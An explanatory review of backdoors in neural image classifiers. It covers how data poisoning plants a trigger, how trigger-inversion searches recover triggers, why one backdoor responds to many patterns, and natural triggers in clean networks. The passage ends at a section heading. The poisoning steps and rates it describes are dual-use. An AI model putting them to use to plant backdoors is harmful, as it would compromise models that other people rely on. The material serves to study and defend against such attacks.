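# Why one neural network backdoor responds to many different triggers

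## Backdoors, triggers and the question of why many patterns work

A neural network with a backdoor gives a chosen output whenever its input contains a particular pattern, and behaves normally otherwise. The pattern is called the trigger, and the chosen output is called the target class. Researchers have built backdoors into language models, malware detectors and game-playing agents, but backdoors are best studied in image classifiers, where a trigger can be as simple as a small white square in the corner of a photograph.

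An attacker who plants a backdoor usually trains the network on one trigger, but the trained network often responds to others as well, including patterns that look nothing like the original. This became a research problem around 2019, when people began searching trained networks for hidden triggers and kept finding ones the attacker had not used. Researchers have not yet settled why this happens.

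### How poisoning creates a backdoor

An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values and computes a score for each class on a fixed list. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the scores match the labels on a large set of example images. Poisoning changes some of those examples but not the rest of the training process.

The earliest method, BadNets, dates from 2017. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, describes its steps. The attacker picks a target class, such as "airplane", and a trigger, such as a small patch, then stamps the patch on some of the training images, relabels those images "airplane" whatever they show, and mixes them back in with the untouched ones. Someone then trains a network on the full set in the ordinary way. Because every image with the patch is labeled "airplane", the network learns to associate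 the patch with that label.

Planting a backdoor takes surprisingly few altered images. In *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, Qiao, Yang and Li (2019) used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. They poisoned 1% of the 50,000 training images, or about 500, with a three-by-three-pixel patch, then trained an already competent network for ten more passes. They tested 51 different patches, each planted in its own copy of the network. On average, the backdoor worked on 98.7% of attempts, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. *What Do Deep Nets Learn?* (2021) offers a reason why so few images are enough: a network can memorize a single predictive pattern for an entire class.

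A poisoning rate of 1% is low for this literature. Wang, Yao and colleagues poisoned between 10% and 20% of their training images in *Neural Cleanse* (2019). The 1% figure in their paper is the share of the image's area that the patch covers, not the share of images poisoned.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of images from outside the target class that the model assigns to that class when the trigger is added. It excludes images that already belong to the target class, because classifying them correctly would count as a success even if the trigger had no effect.

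In symbols, let $x$ be an image with true label $y$, $t$ the trigger, $A(x,t)$ the image with the trigger stamped on it, $c$ the target class, and $f_w$ the classifier with weights $w$. Let $\ell$ be a penalty that grows as the classifier's scores move away from the label. Poisoned training at rate $r$ then looks for weights that make this sum small:

$$L(w)=\sum_{(x,y)}\begin{cases}\ell\big(f_w(A(x,t)),\,c\big) & \text{with probability } r\\[2pt] \ell\big(f_w(x),\,y\big) & \text{with probability } 1-r\end{cases}$$

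It also helps to cut the classifier in two and write

$$f(x)=g(\varphi(x)).$$

Here the feature extractor $\varphi$ is the part of the network up to a chosen inner layer. It turns the image into a list of activations, which is a point in feature space, and the final classifier $g$ turns that point into class scores. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) divide the network just before the last layer. In the networks they study, $\varphi$ reduces a CIFAR-10 image from 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours) to 512. The output of $g$ depends only on those 512 numbers, so two images that map to the same point in feature space must receive the same class scores, even if they look quite different.

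### Searching a finished model for its trigger

Trigger inversion is a way to check a downloaded classifier for a backdoor without access to its training data. It searches for a pattern that makes the model assign inputs to one particular class.

The version that Wang and colleagues introduced describes a candidate trigger by two grids, a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$. The pattern holds colours. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern's colour replaces the original one:

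$$A(x,m,\Delta)=(1-m)\cdot x+m\cdot\Delta.$$

The search then adjusts $m$ and $\Delta$ by gradient descent, small step after small step, so as to minimize

$$\ell\big(f(A(x,m,\Delta)),\,c\big)+\lambda\,|m|$$

over a supply of clean images. The left-hand term is low when stamped images come out as class $c$. The right-hand term penalizes large masks, and without it the search could simply paste a picture of an airplane over everything. Wang and colleagues tune $\lambda$ as they go, so that the pattern keeps working on more than 99% of the images.

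Defenders don't know the target class in advance, so they repeat the search for every class and compare the sizes of the patches they find. If one class needs a far smaller patch than the others, they suspect it is the target.

Trigger inversion is still in use. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence community research programme on hidden backdoors, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) judge it to be arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds. It has also been applied beyond images. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a European Space Agency competition in which more than 200 teams tried to reconstruct the triggers in 45 models that forecast spacecraft telemetry. The organizers' baseline was adapted from *Neural Cleanse*.

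The formula does not include the attacker's trigger. The search stops at a small pattern that works, called the reversed trigger, which often differs from the trigger used in training. The search may also find a pattern in a network that nobody poisoned, so it needs a clean-model control, which means running the same search on a comparable model trained without a backdoor.

### What counts as another trigger

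People who write that a backdoor has "many triggers" may have any of three things in mind.

One reason many patterns work is that a backdoor tolerates some distortion, so the trained patch still works when it is a little faded, shifted or partly covered. This tolerance has limits. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) showed that attacks with a fixed patch become vulnerable when the patch on the test image does not match the one used in training. Some tolerance is also deliberate. Qiao and colleagues stamped their patches at random locations during training, so their networks were trained to respond to a patch even in an unusual corner.

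A backdoored classifier can also have universal triggers that look unlike the one it was trained on. A trigger is universal if the same fixed pattern works on most images. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, made patches of plain colour or cropped them from computer-altered images, without access to the original trigger. The patches worked on images that had not been used to make them.

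Some perturbations are computed separately for each input. An optimizer adjusts an image's pixels until the network classifies it as the target class. Abad and colleagues call these perturbations "alternative triggers" and leave the construction of universal ones to future work. These perturbations are closely related to ordinary adversarial examples, the small tailored changes that can mislead even networks with no backdoor. A perturbation that makes the network classify a cat as a dog may exploit the backdoor, or only what the network has learned about dogs, a difficulty that Abad and colleagues acknowledge.

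The main puzzle is why universal triggers that look unlike the trained one work. Like the trained trigger, such a pattern is a single stamp that overrides the content of nearly any picture, but it never appeared in the poisoned data. Distorted copies of the trained trigger are less puzzling, since networks routinely recognize slightly altered versions of things they have seen. Per-input perturbations can still be useful evidence about feature space, but each shows only that one image can be moved across the decision boundary.

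### Why the extra triggers need explaining

Wang and colleagues define a backdoor as a hidden pattern that produces unexpected behaviour "if and only if a specific trigger is added to an input". This definition roughly describes what an attacker tries to build, and it excludes alternative triggers.

The training loss $L(w)$ permits other triggers to work but does not require them to, because it includes only one trigger, $t$. There are 512 possible three-by-three patches in pure black and white, so 511 of them have no term in the loss. In full colour, there are around $10^{65}$ possible patches. A network that classified images with the trained patch as "airplane" and was unaffected by all other patches would fit the poisoned data just as well.

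Clean images somewhat limit which patterns can trigger the backdoor. A correctly labeled CIFAR-10 photograph contains 900 overlapping three-by-three squares, so training penalizes a network that predicts "airplane" in response to textures common in photographs. Training does little to discourage responses to the strange patches attackers tend to use, because those patches rarely appear in clean images.

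A neural network gives an output for every input, including images unlike any it saw in training, but a few unfamiliar pixels normally don't change the class it predicts. When Abad and colleagues added their triggers to images and showed them to clean networks, the networks predicted the target class at about the chance rate, around 10% on CIFAR-10. An explanation therefore has to account for why, after a network is poisoned with one patch, so many other patches lead it to predict the same class.

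### What "non-convex" refers to

Non-convexity is a common first answer to why many patterns work, but the word is used for three different claims. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. A bowl has this shape, so going steadily downhill leads to the bottom. An egg carton is not convex, and going downhill leads only to the nearest hollow, which is called a local optimum. A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points, as a disc does but a crescent does not.

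The training loss is a non-convex function of the weights, so two training runs on the same data can reach different weights if they start from different random points. The resulting networks can then respond differently to unfamiliar patches.

Trigger inversion searches for a mask and a pattern while the trained model's weights stay fixed, and its objective is a non-convex function of the trigger. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue in *TABOR*, which refines *Neural Cleanse*, that because deep networks are non-convex, the search will always reach some local optimum, for any class and any model. On a clean model, they count this result as a false alarm. On a backdoored model, it may be the trained trigger or an incorrect one. A local optimum need not be a good trigger, and some of the patterns they recovered misled the model on only some of the images.

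Whether a loss is convex in the weights doesn't determine whether it is convex in the input, or vice versa. A toy network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn, with loss $(w_1w_2x-y)^2$, is non-convex in the weights (when $x$ and $y$ are nonzero) but convex in the input $x$. The reverse happens when logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, is fitted on top of fixed wavy features such as $\sin x$. Its loss is convex in the weights but wavy, and so non-convex, in the input.

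The set of working triggers may itself be non-convex. For a given size and placement of the patch, define the valid trigger set at threshold $\beta$ as

$$V_\beta=\{\,t:\mathrm{ASR}(t)>\beta\,\}.$$

Qiao and colleagues modelled such sets at thresholds of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, using the network's average score for the target class as a proxy for the success rate. They describe the sets they recovered as continuous, but sometimes split into several distinct clusters. The set $V_\beta$ is convex if blending any two working triggers, in any proportion, always gives another working trigger. A network trained on a checkerboard patch also responded to the checkerboard with black and white swapped, and to some transitional patterns in between. An even blend of the two checkerboards is a uniform grey square. If grey falls below the threshold, the set is non-convex, even if a path of other working patterns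 connects the two checkerboards. The clusters are weaker evidence because they appeared in t-SNE plots, flattened maps that keep near neighbours together but distort larger distances.

If the loss that the search minimizes is a convex function of the patch, the patches with a loss below any given level form a convex set. So if the patches below some level form a non-convex set, the loss is non-convex. But a non-convex loss can still have a convex set of low-loss patches.

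### Capacity and the candidate explanations

The capacity of a class of models is how many different input-output rules its members can represent, including rules unrelated to the main task. Straight lines that divide points on a sheet of paper have little capacity because they cannot make an exception for a small cluster of points on the wrong side, while curves with enough bends can. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) gives this idea a formal measure and describes learning a backdoor as "learning two classifiers in one".

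There are five proposed explanations for the extra triggers, and more than one could be true. The first is that training, or the search for triggers, is non-convex, so its landscape has many separate low points that correspond to different working triggers. The second is that a large network has so much more capacity than its main task requires that it can hold rules for patterns nobody intended. Abad and colleagues favour the third, that $\varphi$ maps many different pixel patterns to the same region of feature space, where $g$ gives the target class. The fourth is that training makes the margin, the amount by which the target class outscores its nearest rival on a triggered image, so large that patterns some distance from the trained trigger still produce the target class. The fifth is that gradient training teaches the network whatever partial cue separates stamped images from clean ones,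 such as a colour or a sharp contrast, so any other patch with the same cue also works.

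## Measurements of how many patterns activate one backdoor

The first measurements were a by-product of trigger inversion. Wang and colleagues searched for triggers in six backdoored networks and compared the ones they recovered with the ones used in training. Four of the networks had learned from poisoned data to respond to a white square in the bottom right corner. One of these classified handwritten digits, one classified traffic signs, and two recognized faces. The other two networks, also face recognizers, came from an earlier attack in which the attackers designed the trigger to excite particular neurons.

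The recovered triggers worked slightly better than the originals, with attack success rates above 97.5% in every network, compared with above 97.0% for the originals. Some of the recovered triggers were very different in size from the originals.

| Network | Trained trigger (pixels) | Recovered trigger (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, white square | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs, white square | 16 | 14.7 |
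| Faces (YouTube Face), white square | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces (PubFig), white square | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces, square designed around neurons | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Faces, watermark designed around neurons | 3,598 | 574.2 |

The recovered sizes are not whole numbers because the search allows partly transparent pixels.

In the four poisoned networks, the recovered trigger sat in the same corner as the white square and looked like an incomplete or discoloured copy of it. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the mismatch. The search penalizes large masks, so it drops pixels that aren't needed to activate the backdoor, and the network "may not learn the exact shape and color of the trigger." A fragment of the white square that still works shows tolerance to distortion. The last two networks are harder to explain this way, because their recovered triggers appeared in a different part of the image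 and looked nothing like the original.

In a repair experiment, Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how strongly the recovered trigger activated them, then switched them off, starting with the most strongly activated. In the traffic-sign network, switching off 30% of the neurons disabled both the recovered trigger and the original. In the face network with the designed square, doing the same reduced the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the original still worked 87.3% of the time. So the two triggers in the face network reached the same class partly through different neurons.

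Retraining worked better. Wang and colleagues stamped the recovered trigger on clean images, kept the correct labels and trained each of the six networks for one more pass. The original trigger then worked at most 6.7% of the time in any network. For the two networks with designed triggers, this is weak evidence about what the recovered and original triggers had in common, since retraining on clean images alone reduced the originals' success rates to 10.9% and 0%. The four poisoned networks provide better evidence, because their triggers still worked more than 93% of the time after retraining on clean images alone, so the recovered trigger made the difference.

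They also ran one test with a known number of triggers. They trained a traffic-sign network on nine white squares that differed only in position and had the same target class. Each search returns one pattern, however many exist, so one run found only one of the nine. It took three rounds of searching and retraining to bring the success rate of all nine below 5%.

### Mapping a whole set of working patches

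To study the mismatch, Qiao and colleagues planted one three-by-three patch in a CIFAR-10 network and ran the search repeatedly from different random starting points. They got very different patches and knew of "no apparent explanation" for this.

The networks were copies of ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer image classifier. To choose the patches, the researchers started with the 512 possible patterns of black and white pixels and kept only one from each set of patterns that could be turned into one another by rotation, flipping or swapping black and white. That left the 51 patches described earlier.

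A three-by-three colour patch is a list of 27 numbers, or a point in a 27-dimensional space. Qiao and colleagues wanted the whole region of that space where patches work, which is the valid trigger set $V_\beta$. Testing random points would be far too slow, so they trained a second, smaller network, a generator $G$, that turns random noise $z$ into patches. For a threshold $\beta$, the generator's training minimizes

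$$\max\big(0,\ \beta-F(G(z))\big)-\alpha\,\hat H(G).$$

Here $F(t)$ is the backdoored network's average score for the target class when patch $t$ is stamped on test images, and $\hat H(G)$ estimates the entropy of the generator's output, a measure of how widely its patches are spread. The first term is zero once a patch scores above $\beta$, so there is no reward for finding a stronger one. The second term pushes the patches apart. Together, the two terms should make the generator fill $V_\beta$ evenly instead of settling on one point. Repeating this with thresholds of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 gives nested sets.

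The results depended on $\alpha$, which sets the balance between the terms. When $\alpha$ was zero, the generator produced a few nearly identical patches, and when it was 10, the patches varied so much that many didn't work. Qiao and colleagues chose 0.1. At that setting, the sets nested roughly as they should, with most of each stricter set lying inside the looser one.

With the threshold at 0.8, the generated patches had an average success rate above 94.3% in all 51 networks. When Qiao and colleagues aimed the generator at the other nine classes, the average never rose above 5.8%. Each network was therefore vulnerable to many small patches, but only for one class.

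Many of the generated patches worked more often than the trained trigger, so the trained trigger need not be the pattern to which the network responds most strongly. The improvement could only be slight, because the trained triggers already worked almost every time.

The checkerboard and its colour-swapped version are the clearest example. The threshold for the checkerboard network's map was 0.9, so both were strong triggers. The two patches are as far apart in pixel values as two patches can be, since they differ at every pixel. Simple tolerance to small changes cannot explain both triggers unless the backdoor also responds to a great many patches in between.

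The connection between the two checkerboards may have a simpler explanation, though. If the swapped checkerboard shifts sideways by one pixel, six of its nine pixels match the original's. Qiao and colleagues stamped their triggers at random positions during training, and ResNet-18 applies the same filters across the whole image. Both encourage the network to ignore a one-pixel shift, so it may process the two checkerboards similarly. Qiao and colleagues also picked this example by hand, and the sets they recovered for other triggers had quite different shapes.

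Their retraining experiment covered all 51 networks and is better evidence of how wide the sets are. They fine-tuned each network on correctly labeled images that carried recovered triggers, then measured how often the original trigger still worked. When they used a single recovered trigger, repeating the test ten times per network, the original trigger's success rate ranged from 2.4% to 51.4%, depending heavily on which trigger the search had found. When they used patches drawn from the generator with the threshold at 0.9, the success rate averaged 3.4% and was 5.9% at worst. Retraining on the true trigger, which a defender would not normally have, gave an average of 2.4%.

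Unlearning one working patch nearly removed the backdoor in some networks, but in others a different patch could still activate it half the time, which shows that the working patches were not all interchangeable. Qiao and colleagues got similar results with ten patches of random colours on both CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100, so the effect does not depend on stark black-and-white patterns.

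The method's map is limited because its generator makes patches of one fixed size and shape, and the user has to know the size in advance. The network's score is also an imperfect proxy for the success rate, since a patch that scores 0.6 on every image has a success rate of 100%.

### Clusters from repeated searches

A simpler approach is to run an ordinary search many times and see what it finds. *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks* (Harikumar, Le and colleagues, 2020) did this with ten networks trained on German traffic signs. Each network had its own trigger, a two-by-two patch of random colours, and had learned to respond to it anywhere in the image. The networks had only four layers, and 10% of their training images carried the trigger.

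They searched for a patch that made the network give the same output for every image, without aiming at a particular class. The search minimized the differences between the outputs for all pairs of stamped images. They ran it from 50 random starting patches per network and reported that all the resulting patches were equally effective, but only some resembled the trained trigger.

Harikumar and colleagues treated each two-by-two colour patch as a list of 12 numbers and grouped the 50 patches from each network using k-means, a standard method for sorting points into clusters. They usually found four to six clusters. They suggest that the clusters arise as the network learns to classify both genuine examples of the target class and stamped images of everything else as the target class.

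Harikumar and colleagues expected one cluster to contain the trained trigger, and looked for the recovered patch closest to it. On a colour scale from 0 to 1, the typical error per value was between 0.12 and 0.22, with an average of 0.17. They describe these patches as almost identical to the originals, which is generous, because the nearest of 50 patches with purely random colours would typically be off by about 0.25. The recovered patches were closer than chance would explain, but not by a wide margin.

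The number of clusters may also differ from the number of separate regions of working patches. K-means divides any set of points into groups, even points from one continuous region, and 50 points are few in 12 dimensions. Each cluster marks a place where gradient descent tended to stop, so two clusters could belong to one connected region. The experiment does show that the recovered patches spread well beyond the neighbourhood of the trained trigger in all ten networks.

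### Triggers made without the original

These experiments used tiny patches on tiny images. Sun and colleagues instead used patches of 30 by 30 pixels on full-sized photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and had a person do the search rather than a program.

Sun and colleagues first made the poisoned classifier harder to fool by placing a noise-removing network in front of it and taking its most common answer over many noisy copies of an image. Faint changes no longer affect such a classifier, so an optimizer must make large, visible alterations to change its answer. When they altered photographs in this way, dense spots of colour appeared. In a series of classifiers trained on differently coloured triggers, the spots mostly matched the trigger's colours, except when the trigger was random noise. A person then picked a promising spot and either cropped it or made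 a plain patch in its colour.

The table compares the success rates of these patches and other patches on five-class classifiers, each poisoned by one of three methods. Unlike BadNets, the hidden-trigger and clean-label methods leave the poisoned images correctly labelled.

| Patch | BadNets | Hidden-trigger | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by a person | 89.2% | 82.3% | 67.9% |
| Trained trigger | 72.6% | 74.6% | 59.0% |
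| Generated by the method of Qiao and colleagues | 43.6% | 50.3% | 40.1% |
| Cropped at random from altered images | 11.0% | 14.3% | 18.0% |

Here the alternative triggers outperform the original by meaningful margins. In the BadNets classifier, a second hand-picked patch reached 85.8%, also well above the trained trigger. The same classifier looks much less vulnerable when the patches come from the generator, so any estimate of how many patterns activate a backdoor depends on the search method. The comparison puts the generator at some disadvantage, because Qiao and colleagues built it for patches of 27 numbers and a 30-by-30 colour patch has 2,700.

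The way Sun and colleagues trained the classifiers may have made alternative triggers unusually easy to find. For the BadNets and hidden-trigger versions, they retrained only the last layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier pretrained on ImageNet. The feature extractor $\varphi$ therefore never adapted to the trigger, and the last layer had to detect it using features learned from ordinary photographs. Any other patch that excited those features would have had much the same effect. This might also be why the original triggers were fairly weak. The clean-label classifiers are less affected by this problem because they were ResNets initialized with weights trained to resist adversarial examples, but the hand-picked patch still beat the original trigger there by nine points.

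Sun and colleagues also tested networks they had not trained, taking 20 poisoned classifiers from each of the first four rounds of the TrojAI competition. They did not know the exact triggers, and they left out classifiers whose trigger was a colour filter over the whole image. The average success rate of their patches fell from 98.8% in the first round to 95.2%, 88.0% and 82.2% in the next three, as the backdoors became more complex.

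To test whether bright, unusual colours reveal the trigger, Sun and colleagues trained a two-class classifier on a "camouflaged" trigger, a black-and-white pattern whose colours also occur in photographs of pandas, one of the animals they used. This time the altered images had no coloured spots, although their black areas tended to have straight horizontal or vertical edges, as the trigger did. Patches cropped from more heavily altered images looked like noise but still worked 88.6% and 83.0% of the time, against 75.8% for the original trigger. However, they tested their two-class networks on only 50 images, and at that sample size a success rate of 80% has a standard error of nearly six percentage points. The patches clearly work, but it is uncertain whether they work better than the original.

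Large, vivid patches can also mislead networks that have no backdoor, so Sun and colleagues repeated the procedure on clean classifiers. They had to alter the images more strongly before any pattern appeared, and the ImageNet classifiers made few errors on images with the resulting patches. But two clean classifiers from TrojAI classified "more than half" of the patched images correctly, so they may still have made many errors. Those errors may be spread over several classes, so the error rate may overstate how often a patch produces one particular class.

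In their user study, fifteen people with a computing background but no familiarity with backdoors each examined 50 TrojAI classifiers and decided which were poisoned. Five used the full method, and the patches they made had a success rate of 97% on poisoned classifiers and 6% on clean ones. Another five worked from ordinary adversarial examples, without the noise-removal step, and their patches had success rates of 80% and 5%. For patches cropped at random, the rates were 8% and 3%. The first group also told poisoned classifiers from clean ones 89% of the time, compared with 68% for the second group. A third group, which saw only maps of which pixels had influenced the classifier, was right 52% of the time, about the rate of guessing.

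Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their expertise may have biased the patches they chose. The study partly addresses this concern about human selection because its participants had no such expertise. But they worked on the easiest round of TrojAI, and a person who tries several patches and keeps the best will always report a higher number than the typical patch would. All of these results are for opaque patches, and the procedure does not carry over directly to triggers that warp an image or blend into it.

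These averages also don't show how much the effect varies between networks. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) repeats the reconstruction on other poisoned networks. In one group, about 97% of attempts with the reconstructed patches succeeded, but in convolutional networks trained on photographs of house numbers, only about 27% did.

### A trigger designed to have relatives

The newest measurements use faint patterns instead of patches. On average, these patterns change no pixel by more than about a tenth of the colour range. *Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained each network on one such trigger, then tested it on related patterns that were not in its training data.

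In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% poisoning, the trained trigger worked 99.5% of the time and the family 97.1%. The result held across five datasets and five network designs, including two vision transformers, which process images differently from a ResNet. At 1% poisoning, the family's average success rate was between 92.9% and 99.9%, and never more than 3.5 points below the trained trigger's.

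Feng and colleagues designed the trained trigger so that related triggers would also work, and they selected the related triggers with the same aim. Most of the more conventional backdoors they put through an equivalent test lost more of their success. The high figures therefore show how far one trained trigger can generalize under favourable conditions, but they are a poor guide to how far an ordinary white square generalizes.

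The comparisons within the CIFAR-10 experiment are more useful for that purpose. Feng and colleagues created the family by varying the trigger along a restricted set of directions. Random variants along those directions, with no further selection, worked 75.0% of the time, with a standard deviation of 9.9 points between variants. Variants that departed in other directions worked 10.1% of the time, about the chance rate for ten classes. When Feng and colleagues spread the variants evenly over the original directions instead of drawing them at random, the average rose from 75.0% to 91.4%.

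### Volume and model size

None of these experiments measures what fraction of all possible patches activates a backdoor. Every one of the 50 searches that Harikumar and colleagues ran on a network ended at a working patch because gradient descent moves toward such patches, and it would find them even if they made up one part in a billion of the space. The random crops that Sun and colleagues tested were not themselves optimized or selected, and they worked only 8% to 20% of the time. They came from images that an optimizer had already altered, so these rates probably overstate how well a truly random patch would do. Working patterns therefore seem to be rare, at least for larger patches, even though optimization finds them easily.

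Qiao and colleagues came closest to measuring the volume. If a generator spreads its patches evenly over a set of volume $V$, their entropy is $\log V$, so a good estimate of the entropy also gives an estimate of the volume. In theory, their method uses these volumes to weight the three nested sets, but in practice they mixed the sets in roughly equal parts, which was enough for repairing networks. They published no volumes. They also didn't test all 512 black-and-white patches on one of their networks and count the ones that worked, though a computer could do this quickly.

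The per-image perturbations of Abad and colleagues don't show how many patterns activate one backdoor either, because none of them is a fixed pattern. They succeeded on 63% to 100% of images across three datasets and two network designs.

There is also little evidence on whether larger networks respond to more patterns. Harikumar and colleagues used a four-layer network and Qiao and colleagues an 18-layer one, but their patches, datasets and search methods also differed, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of size. Feng and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison by training both ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 on the same five datasets. On CIFAR-10 at 1% poisoning, the success rate of the family of new patterns was 2.4 percentage points below the trained trigger's in ResNet-18 and equal to it in ResNet-34. On the other four datasets, the gap was no wider in ResNet-34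 than in ResNet-18. However, the differences are small, all the success rates are above 94%, and both networks were tested on patterns chosen to succeed, so a larger network might respond slightly more reliably to the same patterns without responding to more of them.

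## Whether models without a backdoor accept such patterns too

Clean networks also have small universal triggers, though these are usually larger than the smallest alternative triggers in poisoned networks. This partly supports the view that alternative triggers are just ordinary adversarial patterns. If the searches in the last section, which were run on poisoned networks, found equally small and reliable patterns in clean ones, that view would be right and there would be nothing about backdoors to explain.

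### Adversarial perturbations and patches

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that makes a network give a wrong answer but wouldn't change a person's answer. Some researchers limit how much each pixel can change, for instance to 8 of 255 brightness levels, but let every pixel change. Others limit the number of pixels and let those change completely. An adversarial patch replaces only one small area of the image.

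Sun and colleagues point out that an image with a backdoor trigger is also an adversarial example by this definition, because it is a slightly altered image that the network gets wrong.

The difference between per-input and universal patterns matters more. For an image $x$ and target class $c$, let

$$S_x=\{\,t: f(A(x,t))=c\,\}$$

be the set of patterns that work on that image. An optimizer working on one image needs only a single member of $S_x$. A universal trigger has to belong to $S_x$ for most images at once. Each set can contain many patterns even if no pattern belongs to most of them. So the ease of misleading a clean network about one image is weak evidence that it has universal triggers.

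Sun and Kolter's *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* describes trigger inversion as essentially a search for the smallest universal adversarial patch, and credits this point to an earlier paper. The search does not depend on whether anyone poisoned the network.

Wang, Ding and colleagues, in *Training with More Confidence*, give a geometric version of the rival reading. An opaque patch sets certain pixels to fixed values, so all stamped images lie in one flat slice of the input space. If the network predicts $c$ across that slice, the patch is a trigger, whether or not anyone planted it. They trace both planted and unplanted triggers to activation functions made of straight pieces, which can leave parts of a network behaving linearly. They also prove that a trigger corresponds to exactly one such slice, but the theorem assumes that the trigger always works and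 that no other triggers exist, so it doesn't apply to a network with alternative triggers.

### Natural backdoors

A natural backdoor is a fixed pattern that makes a normally trained network assign most images, or most images of one class, to a particular other class. Some of these patterns clearly come from features of the target class. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) shows a patch with what look like a junco's eyes and beak, which made a clean ImageNet classifier mistake most hummingbirds for juncos. In a clean traffic-sign classifier, two classes were blue octagons with different symbols in the middle. The patch that made the classifier mistake the first sign for the second resembled the second sign's symbol.

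The size of the natural trigger found depends on the search method. In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, Tao, Shen and colleagues looked for a pattern that would make a clean CIFAR-10 network classify airplanes as dogs. The *Neural Cleanse* method found a pattern that changed 725 of the image's 1,024 pixels and succeeded 66% of the time. Their own method found one that changed 39 pixels and succeeded 83% of the time.

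They argue that multiplying a mask by a pattern, as the older formula does, creates many local optima and leaves hundreds of pixels slightly altered. Their version has no mask. It gives each pixel two adjustable numbers, one for raising its value and one for lowering it. The size penalty passes each number through a curve that is flat at both ends, which favors leaving a pixel alone or changing it completely.

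In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 normally trained models, most of them image classifiers, and found at least one natural backdoor in each. The table gives some measured sizes from the three papers.

| Clean network | Change of class | Pixels changed | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Airplane to dog | 39 (3.8% of the image) | 83% | Tao, Shen and colleagues |
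| ImageNet | Eight pairs of classes | 432–822 (0.9–1.6%) | 54–72% | Tao, Shen and colleagues |
| ImageNet | Hummingbird to junco | 625 | 78% | Liu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | Any class to one target | About 22 × 22 (0.9%) | 93.8% | Tao, Wang and colleagues |

The last row is the best evidence for the rival interpretation because its patch is universal and was tested on all 50,000 validation images. The patch covers about a fifth of the area of the planted trigger that Tao, Wang and colleagues used for comparison.

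A search of 20 clean CIFAR-10 networks found universal patches no larger than a planted trigger. The patches worked 88.3% of the time on average, and 75.9% in the most resistant network. Each network's rate is the highest among the five or six target classes tried. Faint patterns blended over the whole image did nearly as well, at 86.4%.

Natural triggers seem to come mainly from the training data. Tao, Wang and colleagues built patterns that worked on three CIFAR-10 networks at once, then tried them on five networks with other designs. Most of the patterns still worked more than 70% of the time. The researchers suspect that networks trained on the same photographs pick up the same superficial cues for a class.

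### Running the same search on a clean network

A comparison with a clean network is only fair if both networks have the same design and training images, and the patterns are the same size. In the CIFAR-10 networks of Qiao and colleagues, nine-pixel patches worked reliably, but only for the backdoor's class. The 39-pixel airplane-to-dog pattern is more than four times as large, so it doesn't show that a clean network would respond to nine pixels. If a search allows large enough patterns, though, it will find one that works on almost any network. Liu and colleagues ran a trigger-inversion scanner called ABS on 552 clean TrojAI networks, and when they allowed triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it wrongly flagged more than 400 of the networks as backdoored.

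The search also has to be good enough to find natural triggers. *Neural Cleanse* would have made the clean CIFAR-10 network seem much safer than it was.

A weaker comparison is to test a pattern made on a poisoned network on a clean one. If the pattern fails there, it probably doesn't rely on a cue that every network learns from those images. But the clean network may have triggers of its own that are just as small, and only a new search on that network would find them.

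In the TrojAI programme's final report, Reese and colleagues describe the test that most closely matches planted triggers in size and position. It used networks that classify traffic signs in 256-by-256-pixel images. The testers optimized patches of three sizes and placed them on the sign or in a corner of the background. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of it, as the planted triggers did. The patches had to produce a consistent wrong answer, but it could be any class.

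Large background patches worked on almost every network, clean or poisoned, probably because the network treated them as the main sign. Overall, success rates were similar for clean and poisoned networks, though slightly lower on average for the poisoned ones. But for small and medium patches on the sign, only poisoned networks had a group with unusually high success rates.

The testers then looked at the small patches that worked on more than 80% of images in poisoned networks. When the planted trigger affected the class of sign the testers had started from, 73% of these patches led to the same wrong class as the trigger, compared with 18% when it did not. Most of the matching patches looked like the planted trigger, but in one network a patch on the sign had the same effect as a trigger that was a photo filter.

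When the testers removed every patch that shared a starting or target class with a planted trigger, the difference between clean and poisoned networks disappeared. None of the remaining small patches on the sign worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. Poisoning therefore added reliable triggers for particular changes of class to the weaker ones that clean networks also have, but it did not make these networks more fragile in general.

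The content of the patch mattered too. At the smallest patch size on the sign, random noise and pictures of unfamiliar signs almost never worked more than 10% of the time, though plain black patches sometimes did better.

Running the same search on a clean model cannot show whether a particular pattern found in a poisoned network comes from the backdoor. The poisoned network learns from mostly the same images as a clean one, so it probably has natural triggers too, and a search may return either a natural trigger or a planted one. According to *Isolate Trigger* (2025), imprecise searches can recover ordinary image features instead of the planted trigger, especially when the attacker has hidden the trigger among such features.

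### Comparing the target class with other classes

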